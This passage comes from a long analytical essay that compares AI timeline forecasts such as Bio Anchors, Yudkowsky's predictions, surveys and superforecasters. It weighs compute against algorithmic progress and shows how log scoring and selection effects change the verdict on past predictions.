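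How much of the progress is due to compute therefore depends on the period measured. Over ten years, a forecaster could reasonably attribute most of the gain to compute, including much of what is usually counted as algorithmic progress. Over a few months, compute grows much less, so most of the measured improvement in methods probably does come from better methods.

### Kaplan's disclosure

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* still describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that this was no longer true of his company's models. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies slow down when their models pass agreed levels of pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later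 stages of training.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, reports that Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says has dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. He thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. But he considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts for experiments and generating training data.

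Most Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, which is surprisingly low. GPT-4 used about 2×10^25 FLOP in 2023, so this is less than a fivefold increase. If compute for the largest training runs had grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-4, it would have passed 10^27 FLOP by the middle of 2026.

The equation from Ho and colleagues implies that a fivefold increase in training compute adds roughly 0.27 units of ability (0.168 × ln(5)). GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 1.05 units above GPT-4, and the best Claude models of 2026 are stronger than GPT-5. So for the models under 10^26 FLOP that advanced the frontier, the larger training run accounts for at most about a quarter of the improvement since GPT-4. Better methods, better data and more compute used outside the training run must account for the rest.

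However, "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's very strongest models could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, compute may have contributed more to progress at other companies.

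### Compute for experiments

The FLOP count for a model's final training run excludes the compute used in the experiments that led to it. If researchers need compute to discover better methods, then some of the algorithmic progress in Kaplan's account also came from compute.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for this from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

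rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

This is the kind of production function that Hanson asked Moravec for in 1998. It also meets Kosoy's objection, because labour determines how fast methods improve, rather than how good they are. Progress is 3.5 times as fast with ten times the labour alone, 2.8 times as fast with ten times the compute alone, and ten times as fast with ten times both.

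Shulman's premise was that compute had grown much more than labour. If labour grows tenfold and research compute a hundredfold, labour speeds up progress in software research by 0.55 orders of magnitude and compute by 0.9. Compute then accounts for 62% of the acceleration, even though labour has the larger exponent (0.55, against 0.45 for compute). On these assumptions, Shulman could accept everything Kaplan says about algorithms and still attribute most of the acceleration to compute.

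Tadepalli applied the formula in a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which, by his account, attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. He argued that if AI makes researchers more productive, they will have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them more compute as well. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share below 50%.

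This argument depends on Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders can't check what it actually did. Anthropic had most of METR's most informative evidence removed from the published report. The exponents are also assumptions, although Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula.

Researchers can find and test some improvements with little compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* identifies several that help even in very small training runs, including a better way to represent each word's position in a text and a faster way to calculate which words are relevant to each other. Other improvements help only at large scale, so researchers need large experiments to see that they work. Since these produced most of the measured gains in language models, research compute was probably important, but nobody has measured its share well.

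### Necessary, but no longer the best guide

The evidence most clearly supports the claim that compute was necessary. Multiplying Patel and Han's two gains gives an improvement of about 44-fold from six years of public progress, so a run of 10^19 FLOP with the methods and data of 2025 does about as well as one of 4×10^20 FLOP with those of 2019. GPT-3 used roughly 700 times as much compute as even the larger of those runs, and the economical Claude models may have used up to about 300 times as much as GPT-3. The methods people have found therefore need a great deal of compute. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim that a textbook from the far future would let someone build AI on a home computer from 1995.

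The evidence favours compute as the cause of most of the gain in the 2010s, but is too evenly balanced to give an answer for the early 2020s. In the last few years, larger training runs have not been the main cause of progress at Anthropic, and it is unclear whether total compute, including experiments, has been. The version of Shulman's claim that fits Kaplan's disclosure best, that total compute drove progress, is also the hardest to check because companies keep their research compute secret.

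The size of a training run has become a much less useful predictor of a model's ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports data from Kaplan in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Pretraining loss reflects both compute and methods, so a forecaster who knew the effective compute of each model's pretraining would still have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

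The relationship between pretraining and ability has also changed over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of ability have not sped up nearly as much, though they did speed up earlier, when reasoning models arrived. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) finds strong evidence of that earlier acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. A forecaster who tracked only the size of training runs would have had no warning of that acceleration.

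A simple trend over time has done fairly well by comparison. Ho and colleagues tested what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024 by fitting a straight line to the ability of leading models over time, without using compute. That forecast slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The test covers only one year, and the trend may have been steady because compute was growing steadily. But compute has to predict progress better than a straight-line trend to count as the best predictor, and nobody has shown that it does.

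Compute still has practical advantages for forecasting further ahead. Companies order chips and build data centres years before they use them, whereas nobody can plan when the next algorithmic advance like the transformer will arrive. If AI systems take over more of the research, the compute available to run them could also matter more than the size of any training run. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall.

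Shulman advised putting the most effort into modelling whichever input changes most. In 2021 that was compute, but if the sixfold estimate is right, it is now algorithmic progress, which Cotra said she had researched very little.

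## Did the critics and other forecasters do better?

By current expectations, Bio Anchors put AGI about twenty years too late. Anyone who rejected it in 2020 could instead have relied on a critic such as Yudkowsky, a survey of AI researchers, a panel of skilled forecasters, or the past success rate of ambitious research. Yudkowsky was probably right that the date was too late, though he got several details wrong. Most of the published alternatives look no better than Bio Anchors, and the forecasting panel did much worse on the one input where a direct comparison is easy.

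### Yudkowsky's own predictions

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* contains few dates, because Yudkowsky thinks naming years harms people's judgement. He wrote that he had never tried to force himself to produce a median, but admitted that his behaviour seemed to reveal one "well before 2050". This looks right so far, since most informed forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. But AGI hasn't arrived, and "well before 2050" could describe a median of either 2027 or 2039.

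Yudkowsky was more specific elsewhere, though half in jest. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. Alexander noted in *Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky was not being totally serious about the bet. In December 2022, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, in about September 2028. Neither date has passed.

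Yudkowsky also expected a new paradigm if AGI took long enough. He allowed that today's training method, gradient descent, might produce AGI if it did so before anyone had time to develop something more efficient, which probably meant before "say 2040(???)". He added that he knew far less about the speed of discovery than about what must be possible. His prediction fails only if gradient descent produces AGI after 2040, so AGI from today's methods in 2030 would be consistent with it.

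His prediction about GPT is easier to judge. He "mostly" suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to Cotra's estimate of human size and trained with 2021 methods, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. He guessed that it would behave like GPT-4, "but not much better". GPT-4 didn't exist yet, so both models in his comparison were hypothetical.

Nobody has run that exact test. Cotra's brain-sized network would have about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3, and developers have changed the design and training of models since 2021. The available evidence is against him, though. He expected the model's prediction error to level off, but Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the scaling laws have mostly held. He has a partial defence, because much of the improvement in ability since GPT-4 came from reinforcement learning rather than from enlarging the original design.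 Still, anyone who relied on his guess in 2021 would have expected progress to slow soon after GPT-4, but it sped up.

He was wrong about mixture-of-experts, which many developers now use. He said he chose it as an example because it was not his "mainline prediction" that the technique would go anywhere, and he didn't want to draw attention to a method that might bring AGI sooner. The mistake barely weakens his argument, because he also wrote that some other improvement would come along if this one didn't.

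Yudkowsky's early forecasts were much worse. In 1999, when he was nineteen, he called 2020 the most realistic estimate for "seed AI transcendence", in which an AI improves itself far beyond human ability. He also expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. At a science fiction convention, he had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005". He doesn't defend these dates, but he objects to people using them as proof that nobody can do better. He says he now shifts his estimates somewhat later, because events have moved more slowly than he expected.

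Others have judged Yudkowsky's record more harshly. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that at each stage of his career he made a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction about technology, and that he hasn't obviously learned from the failures. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, complained that he had no real record to boast about. The second complaint is stronger for the years since 2021, because he usually attached conditions to his predictions. The conditions made the predictions more accurate as statements of what he believed, but left little that anyone can mark as right or wrong.

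### Do reasoning models count as a new paradigm?

The strongest case for Yudkowsky is his argument that AGI would arrive before the 2050s, either through deep learning or through something better. Alexander calls this reasoning "basically on the mark" in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

This kind of argument can reach the right conclusion even if one half of it is wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives deep learning a 40% chance of producing AGI by 2040 and some new method an independent 40% chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. Yudkowsky could therefore doubt that GPT would keep improving and still be fairly confident that Cotra's date was too late. He deserves credit for the overall conclusion, but less for foreseeing how progress would happen, since he seems to have expected more from new methods than from the ones that worked.

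Some of Yudkowsky's defenders think a new method did arrive with the reasoning models that appeared in 2024. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length, so the models use far more compute when they answer. One critic of Alexander's review pointed out that GPT-5 probably took less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Progress sped up anyway, and the critic argued that reasoning models were exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant, though a smaller one than the move to transformers.

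Alexander had already considered reasoning models and decided that they were too minor to count. Another reader supported him, arguing that longer reasoning had supplied about two years of progress almost for free but couldn't keep doing so, because reasoning past a certain length costs more than hiring a person and reinforcement learning gets much less out of each unit of compute than earlier training does.

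The two sides apply different standards, both of which appear in Yudkowsky's essay. He predicted that whoever built AGI in 2040 would use a method that Cotra didn't know how to use. Reasoning models don't fit that description, because they are still large networks trained by gradient descent. But he also wrote that even a small change within deep learning would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it cut the compute required by more than half in two years. At the measured rate of threefold a year, better methods cut it by a factor of nine in two years. No single technique did this, and reasoning models supplied only part of the recent gains, but Yudkowsky was right that improvements within deep learning could be enough to make the forecast obsolete.

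### The argument of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He believed that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement around it had held badly mistaken views about when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and that these views had controlled how money was spent. He asked for evidence to the contrary, but would not accept as an excuse that people had publicly given a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared them to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who announces that, by his expert analysis, it has a 10% chance of going down within the next week.

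Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, replied that in 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He now put it above 50%, with a median date of about 2031. He accepted that his old forecast might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change had been. But he knew of very few people who had contradicted it at the time with claims that were as specific and more correct. He credited Kokotajlo with doing so, and described Yudkowsky's statements as vague and hard to interpret.

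Karnofsky also argued that a poor forecast need not lead to poor decisions. He thought a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was already enough to justify urgent work, and he had considered what his team should do if only ten, five or three years remained. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the error was harmless. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Cotra agreed that the difference between 2032 and 2050 was "a big deal" and would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities.

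A commenter who had worked at CHAI, an AI safety research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, thought Open Philanthropy looked "great in retrospect" because nearly everyone else had acted between 2016 and 2020 as though AGI was far away. The commenter considered compute-based forecasting flawed but better than any other available method, and thought the dates in Bio Anchors were too late mainly because Cotra left out the help that AI would give to AI research. Alexander's figures don't support that explanation. Adding this effect to the model moved its date only from 2053 to 2043. When Alexander wrote in 2026, such help had barely begun to matter, but effective compute had for years been growing much faster than Cotra expected.

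Yudkowsky had also singled out effective altruists in Oxford. The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* with results from an exercise he ran in 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people each drew a curve showing the probability of AGI by every future year, without seeing the others' curves. The medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

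The middle of these dates is 2034, which looks better today than the date Cotra published three years later. Ord's figures are good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford, but they were of little use to anyone else in 2020 because he disclosed them only in 2025. He also published no model with them that outsiders could check. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that a couple of leading safety researchers were arguing in 2017 for AGI within five years. He thought they had been remarkably right about the importance of scaling but had set the date too early.

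Some replies questioned whether anyone had been shown to be wrong. Barnett pointed out that Cotra had forecast transformative AI, not AGI, and said his own median for transformative AI was still about 2045. The distinction is sound, and Yudkowsky's case is much stronger if the target is AGI than if it is an economic transformation. Another commenter said nobody can yet call a forecast of AGI bad, since AGI hasn't happened. That standard is too strict, because new evidence can make a forecast look worse before its date arrives.

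One commenter compared Cotra and Yudkowsky on the same milestone, AI that could kill everyone and run the economy without people. The commenter guessed that Cotra's median for this would have been about 2056 and inferred from the bet and the tweet that Yudkowsky's was between 2028 and 2030. By those estimates, Yudkowsky will have done better than Cotra if such AI arrives before 2037, and worse if it arrives later. The commenter gave a 55% chance of arrival by 2037 and so considered Yudkowsky very slightly ahead.

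The choice of 2037 makes a large difference. The midpoint between the two medians, 2029 and 2056, is about 2042, which would be more favourable to Yudkowsky. Comparing waiting times by ratio gives a date near 2037. Measured from 2022, the medians are 7 and 34 years away, and 15 years is a little more than twice 7, just as 34 is a little more than twice 15. Both rules are defensible, but if the AI arrived in 2040, Yudkowsky would win under the midpoint rule and lose under the ratio rule.

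Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He had told Cotra that nobody knew the date, and he thought admitting ignorance was better than publishing a wrong answer. The commenter replied that Yudkowsky had repeatedly attacked people who expected AGI around 2050 while rarely objecting to very early dates, and that this implied a forecast. That seems right, because someone with no idea when AGI would come would have had equal reason to criticise confident predictions of 2027. Yudkowsky said in the discussion that the title of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by Kokotajlo and others, had sacrificed credibility, but he admitted he hadn't told them so before they published it.

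### Scoring a whole forecast

The argument was mostly about medians, which are a poor way to compare forecasts. A better way is to look at how much probability each person gave to what actually happened. If one forecaster gave the event a probability p and another gave it q, the first one's advantage, measured in bits, is:

advantage = log₂(p ÷ q)

Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by a certain year and another gave it 10%. If AGI arrives by then, the first forecaster wins by two bits, because 40% is four times 10% and each bit is a factor of two. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the first by four to one.

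If AGI doesn't arrive by that year, the two forecasters gave that outcome probabilities of 60% and 90%, and the one who said 40% for arrival loses by 0.58 bits. The penalty is smaller because both thought this outcome was more likely than not. On average, the 40% forecast scores better if the true chance of AGI arriving by then is above about 23%.

AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Yudkowsky had given that a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. Both had thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky's logarithmic score was one bit better because he had given it twice the probability.

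The fairest way to score forecasts of a date is to divide the future into periods and score each forecaster on the probability they gave to the period in which the event happens. The table compares the figures in Bio Anchors with those of an invented forecaster who expects AI early. Here, the year enough compute becomes affordable counts as the year AI arrives.

| AI arrives | Bio Anchors | Early forecaster | Early forecaster's advantage |
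|---|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 8% | 60% | +2.9 bits |
| 2031 to 2036 | 9% | 20% | +1.2 bits |
| 2037 to 2050 | 29% | 12% | −1.3 bits |
| after 2050 | 54% | 8% | −2.8 bits |

The two medians are more than twenty years apart. If AI arrives in 2034, the early forecaster's median will be off by about five years and Cotra's by eighteen. But the early forecaster will beat Cotra by only about one bit, because the early forecaster put most of the probability on years that have already gone by.

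Comparing medians exaggerates the differences between forecasts most when the probability is spread thinly over many years. Karnofsky gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and about 67% by 2100, which adds only around 0.4 percentage points a year after 2060. At that rate, lowering his 2060 figure by five points would have moved his median to about 2072. A twelve-year gap between two medians can therefore reflect a difference in probability that would hardly affect anyone's score.

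A median also doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. A recent estimate in *Broad Timelines* gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. If the automation takes eight years, someone who remembers only the median may think the forecast failed, even though it gave a 50% chance of taking longer than five years.

Under this scoring, Yudkowsky's advantage over Cotra would be moderate at most. If his bet counts as a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, against the 8% in Bio Anchors, he gains 2.6 bits relative to Cotra if AGI arrives by then and loses 0.9 if it doesn't. This calculation is generous to him because it treats a half-serious bet on human extinction as a forecast of AGI. He never published a distribution, so nobody can calculate his actual score.

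### Researchers and outside views

Other forecasters did publish probabilities. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* fitted smooth curves to several forecasts to compare them at the same dates. The last two columns show each forecast's advantage over Bio Anchors under the scoring rule, calculated from that paper's figures.

| Forecast of transformative AI | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 | If it arrives by 2036 | If it doesn't |
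|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 25% | 41% | 69% | +0.5 bits | −0.1 bits |
| Bio Anchors | 18% | 40% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Karnofsky | over 10% (scored as 10%) | 50% | 67% | −0.8 bits | +0.1 bits |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 11% | 18% | −1.2 bits | +0.2 bits |

The curves are rough. The one for Bio Anchors reaches only 40% by 2060, although Cotra's own calculation passed 50% in 2052. Even so, comparing only medians can mislead. The researchers' median falls after 2060, later than Cotra's, but they gave a higher chance to transformative AI by 2036 and would score better if it came that early.

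Surveys of researchers have produced quite different dates at different times. In one from 2014, the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. AI Impacts later asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date for a 50% chance was 2060 in its 2022 survey and 2047 in its 2023 survey. A thirteen-year shift between consecutive surveys suggests that many respondents were reacting to ChatGPT and had no settled method. The 2014 date may well turn out to be more accurate than Cotra's. But when a survey's date looks wrong, the responses don't show which assumption to correct, whereas a forecaster using a compute-based model can correct its inputs.

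"Semi-informative priors", another Open Philanthropy forecast, took an outside view. It ignored nearly everything known about how AI works and estimated how likely an ambitious research goal is to succeed after a given number of years of trying. In a simplified version, suppose that AI research began in 1956 with a 1 in 300 chance of success in its first year. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year falls to 1 in (300 + n), because each failure suggests that the problem is hard. In 2020, after 64 years of failure, this gives only about a 4% chance of success by 2036.

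The method is a useful starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI. Used on its own, it counts the year GPT-3 came out as another failure and so lowers the probability of success, even though most people who follow the field raised their estimates that year. If transformative AI comes soon, this forecast will look the worst of those in the table.

Economists were even more sceptical. Cotra's report, which Barnett quoted in the 2025 discussion, noted that most of them considered even 6% annual growth in the world economy implausible this century, while she required 20% to 30% for a transformation. They have been right so far, as growth has come nowhere near 20%, but a forecast of no change would have been right too. This is little evidence about the 2030s, because Bio Anchors also gave less than a 10% chance of a transformation by 2030.

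### The superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, allows a more direct test. It asked superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity and let them discuss the questions with specialists. Some questions covered the same inputs as Bio Anchors. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050.

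Cotra had forecast spending of $1 billion for 2025, nearly thirty times the superforecasters' figure for the year before. Their forecasts imply that spending would grow by about 9% a year between 2024 and 2050, although it had been rising several-fold every year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. If so, GPT-4, released five months after the tournament ended, had already passed their figure for 2030. Alexander judged Cotra's forecast of spending growth to be close. This is the clearest case in which a compute-based forecaster beat a respected alternative. The superforecasters' low spending forecasts also explain why using the tournament's inputs in Cotra's model pushed its date back to about 2090.

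Yudkowsky suspected that the superforecasters had worked out what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. As evidence, he said that Open Philanthropy's contest for essays challenging its views on AI had given all the prize money to arguments for later dates and lower risk. Open Philanthropy says it provided no funding specifically for the tournament, though in December 2022 it recommended grants of $6.3 million for the organisers' future research. The commenter who supplied the spending figures added that forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have moved toward Cotra's numbers, and theirs were far lower. It is more likely that the superforecasters underestimated AI, as most people did.

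Yudkowsky also said that the superforecasters had given only a 1% chance of gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another commenter checked the tournament's report and concluded that they had given at least 5%. Yudkowsky's 16% scores 1.7 bits better than a forecast of 5% and four bits better than a forecast of 1%.

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt found a similar weakness when he commissioned forecasts of AI test results from a different group. The group greatly underestimated progress, as did some skilled AI forecasters he had consulted as a check. Models improved on a set of competition mathematics problems faster than almost everyone expected. The better forecasters adjusted quickly after the first surprise, and their probabilities were mostly accurate from then on.

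## Are we crediting only the guesses that came true?

Legg's and Kurzweil's forecasts of when AGI would arrive now seem better than those of most surveys and forecasting panels. But people remember these forecasts largely because the dates have become plausible, while hardly anyone quotes similar calculations that went wrong. If enough people guess, somebody will come close by luck, so judging the method by its famous successes creates a selection effect that makes it look better than it is.

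### One hit among twenty

Suppose twenty people each publish a date for human-level AI, and each has a 10% chance of coming close by luck. The chance that all twenty miss is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one comes close is about 88%.

Now suppose that a sound method would raise each person's chance to 50%, and that you start out 10% confident that their shared method is sound. How much a hit should change your mind depends on what else you know:

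- If you chose one forecaster in advance and that person was right, your confidence should rise to (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 36%.
- If you learn only that somebody among the twenty was right, it should rise to about 11%, because that was likely to happen anyway.
- If you learn how all twenty did, each hit multiplies the odds that the method is sound by five, and each miss multiplies them by five ninths. Six hits would raise your confidence to 32%, but five would lower it to 5%.

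The number of failures matters as much as the number of successes. Three hits in four attempts would raise your confidence to 89%, while three hits in twenty would lower it to less than 0.1%.

Being aware of this bias doesn't seem to protect people from it. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which some participants saw five companies worth over a billion dollars, each with a founder who had dropped out of college. Others saw the same companies, each with a different founder who had graduated. The analysis included only people who had acknowledged that the examples were one-sided. They then bet on whether a dropout or a graduate was more likely to found another such company. Those who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout, and many wrote explanations of why dropouts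 succeed.

Lifchits and colleagues point out that success stories leave out failures and single out one feature that the chosen successes share. Legg and Kurzweil both followed trends in computing, but both were also optimistic about AI. A group of optimists who had made no calculations would probably also include a few who predicted human-level AI near 2030.

### Counting the failures

A fair count needs a rule that ignores how each forecast turned out. The table includes a forecast if its author published it before 2010, gave a date for human-level AI, superintelligence or a working artificial brain, and gave growing computer power as a main reason for that date. It counts each date separately, even when one person gave several. It leaves out Moravec's 1988 book because readers disagree about whether the book gave a date for AI or only for the hardware.

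| Forecast | Target and date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Human equivalence, perhaps in the 1980s | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence, 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| de Garis, 1996 | Artificial brain with a billion neurons, 2001 | Failed |
| Moravec, 1998 | AI around 2020 | Failed |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence by about 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI (Turing test), 2029 | Open |
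| Moravec, 1999 | Human-level robots, 2040 | Open |
| Legg, 2009 | Human-level AGI, 2028 | Open |

The clearest failure came from Hugo de Garis, who led a "brain builder" group at ATR, a research laboratory in Japan. *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (de Garis, 1996) describes his plan to evolve neural circuits inside cellular automata, grids of cells that change state according to their neighbours. Cheap memory could already hold a billion cells, so he saw processor speed as the bottleneck. The best machine updated 200 million cells a second, and he hoped a new one would manage a hundred billion. At that speed, a circuit filling a million cells would take about five milliseconds to grow and test, and evolving a population of 100 circuits for 100 generations would take about a minute. He thought the breakthrough was at most a few years away. In the abstract of a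 1997 talk, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, he still expected to finish on time.

De Garis got the speed he was aiming for, but not the size. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara) describes a machine that updated 150 billion cells a second but could hold at most 40 million neurons, a twenty-fifth of the target. In an account quoted in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002), de Garis put the capacity at nearly 100 million neurons and reported that the project had ended. Unlike the others in the table, his forecast was a plan for one project, and its target of a billion neurons is only about a hundredth of the number in a human brain. But he too inferred that fast enough hardware would lead to an artificial mind.

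The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more careful case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), using two estimates of the brain's speed. The lower was Moravec's 10^14 operations per second. The higher, 10^17, came from multiplying the number of neurons by the connections per neuron, the signals per second and the information in each signal. He expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Both hardware forecasts came true, in 2005 and 2018. He also made what he called a "wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them, but they did not.

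It's hard to say what would count as a failure of Bostrom's main forecast. In the paper's abstract, he offers to outline "the case for believing" that superintelligence will arrive in the first third of this century. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. People will probably remember the paper as a successful prediction if superintelligence arrives by then, but if it doesn't, he can fairly say that he never thought it likely.

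Moravec's date of 2020 is much less famous than his others. He gave it in the 1998 exchange with Hanson and other commentators, when one of them asked why nobody should spend $20 million on a supercomputer for AI. Moravec answered that he was happy to work patiently toward "AI around 2020" without a crash programme that might bring it a few years sooner. He said this in passing, and the next year he published a date of 2040. But if AI had arrived in 2020, anyone looking for a successful prediction in his writings would surely have cited the remark.

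The rule leaves out some other attempts to get from computing speed to intelligence. In the same exchange, Clemmensen guessed that the hardware for human-level AI was already affordable in 1998 and that AI was therefore "merely" a matter of programming. He gave no date for when it would arrive. The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and said that little had come of it.

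Three of the eight forecasts have failed and none has succeeded yet. Legg's and Kurzweil's dates look good only when compared with current expectations, which some people may have got partly from Legg and Kurzweil.

If AGI arrives in 2030, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg will have been about right. By the earlier calculation, three hits in eight would raise confidence in the method from 10% to 42%. If superintelligence follows by 2033 and Bostrom counts as a fourth hit, confidence rises to 87%. If AGI arrives in 2040 instead, only Moravec's last date will have been right, and confidence falls to about 1%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the verdict depends on one or two doubtful cases.

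The list probably also leaves out more failures than successes, because people are less likely to preserve and quote a forecast that went wrong. Adding two forgotten failures to the most favourable case would lower the 87% to 67%.

### Several dates and shared sources

A forecaster who gives several dates has more chances to be right. Moravec appears in the table three times. Suppose a forecaster names three separate periods, each with a 10% chance of being right by luck. AI can arrive in only one of them, so the chance that one is right by luck is 30%. A correct forecast would then raise our confidence in the method from 10% to only 16%, compared with 36% for a forecaster who gave a single date. It is sensible to change a forecast in response to new evidence, but a forecaster who gets credit for the final date should be judged on the earlier ones too.

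The forecasts in the table also aren't independent. Bostrom borrowed both Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed and his explanation for AI's slow progress. Vinge also cited Moravec, and Kurzweil used much the same method a decade after him.

Legg drew mainly on Kurzweil. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and becoming convinced that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially for decades. So if AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, their two successful forecasts will have come partly from the same argument.

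If three forecasters chosen in advance were all independently right, a 10% belief in the method should rise to 93%, but only to 36%, the same as for a single hit, if two of them had copied the third. The evidence from agreement among Moravec's successors falls somewhere between these extremes. Their failures overlap too, so several people who went wrong because of the same bad estimate count as fewer than several failures.

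Some of the agreement is better evidence. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that researchers had estimated the brain's speed from the early stages of hearing and had also arrived at about 10^14. This estimate used a different part of the nervous system from Moravec's, but it still relied on the assumption that a well-understood part of the sensory system is typical of the whole brain.

### Do striking hits show skill?

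An unusual prediction that comes true can be a sign of poor judgement. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) derived this from a mathematical model and found results consistent with it in two laboratory experiments and in economists' forecasts published by the Wall Street Journal.

Extreme events are rare, so a careful forecaster seldom predicts one, while someone who overreacts to weak evidence predicts them often and is sometimes right. Suppose a careful forecaster makes one extreme prediction every fifty years and is right half the time. A reckless one makes an extreme prediction every other year and is right one time in ten. The reckless forecaster will correctly predict five times as many extreme events, even though each of the careful forecaster's predictions is five times as likely to come true.

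The economists' record fits this pattern. Denrell gave the figures in a Harvard Business Review interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013). The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall accuracy. Their forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was among the few to foresee a rise in inflation. He credited his forecast to a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two periods before that success, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

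These results apply only loosely to AI. Economists publish new forecasts every few months, so researchers can compare one hit with a long record, but human-level AI can arrive only once. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang extends the warning to people who foresee a disruptive technology, but the published forecasts she studied concerned interest rates and inflation. Denrell's claim in the interview that bold successes are no evidence of competence is also too strong as a general rule. If most people who made bold predictions in a field had good reasons for them, a bold hit would suggest competence.

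The research suggests that a useful test is to look at the same person's other predictions. Kurzweil is the easiest AI forecaster to test because he made hundreds.
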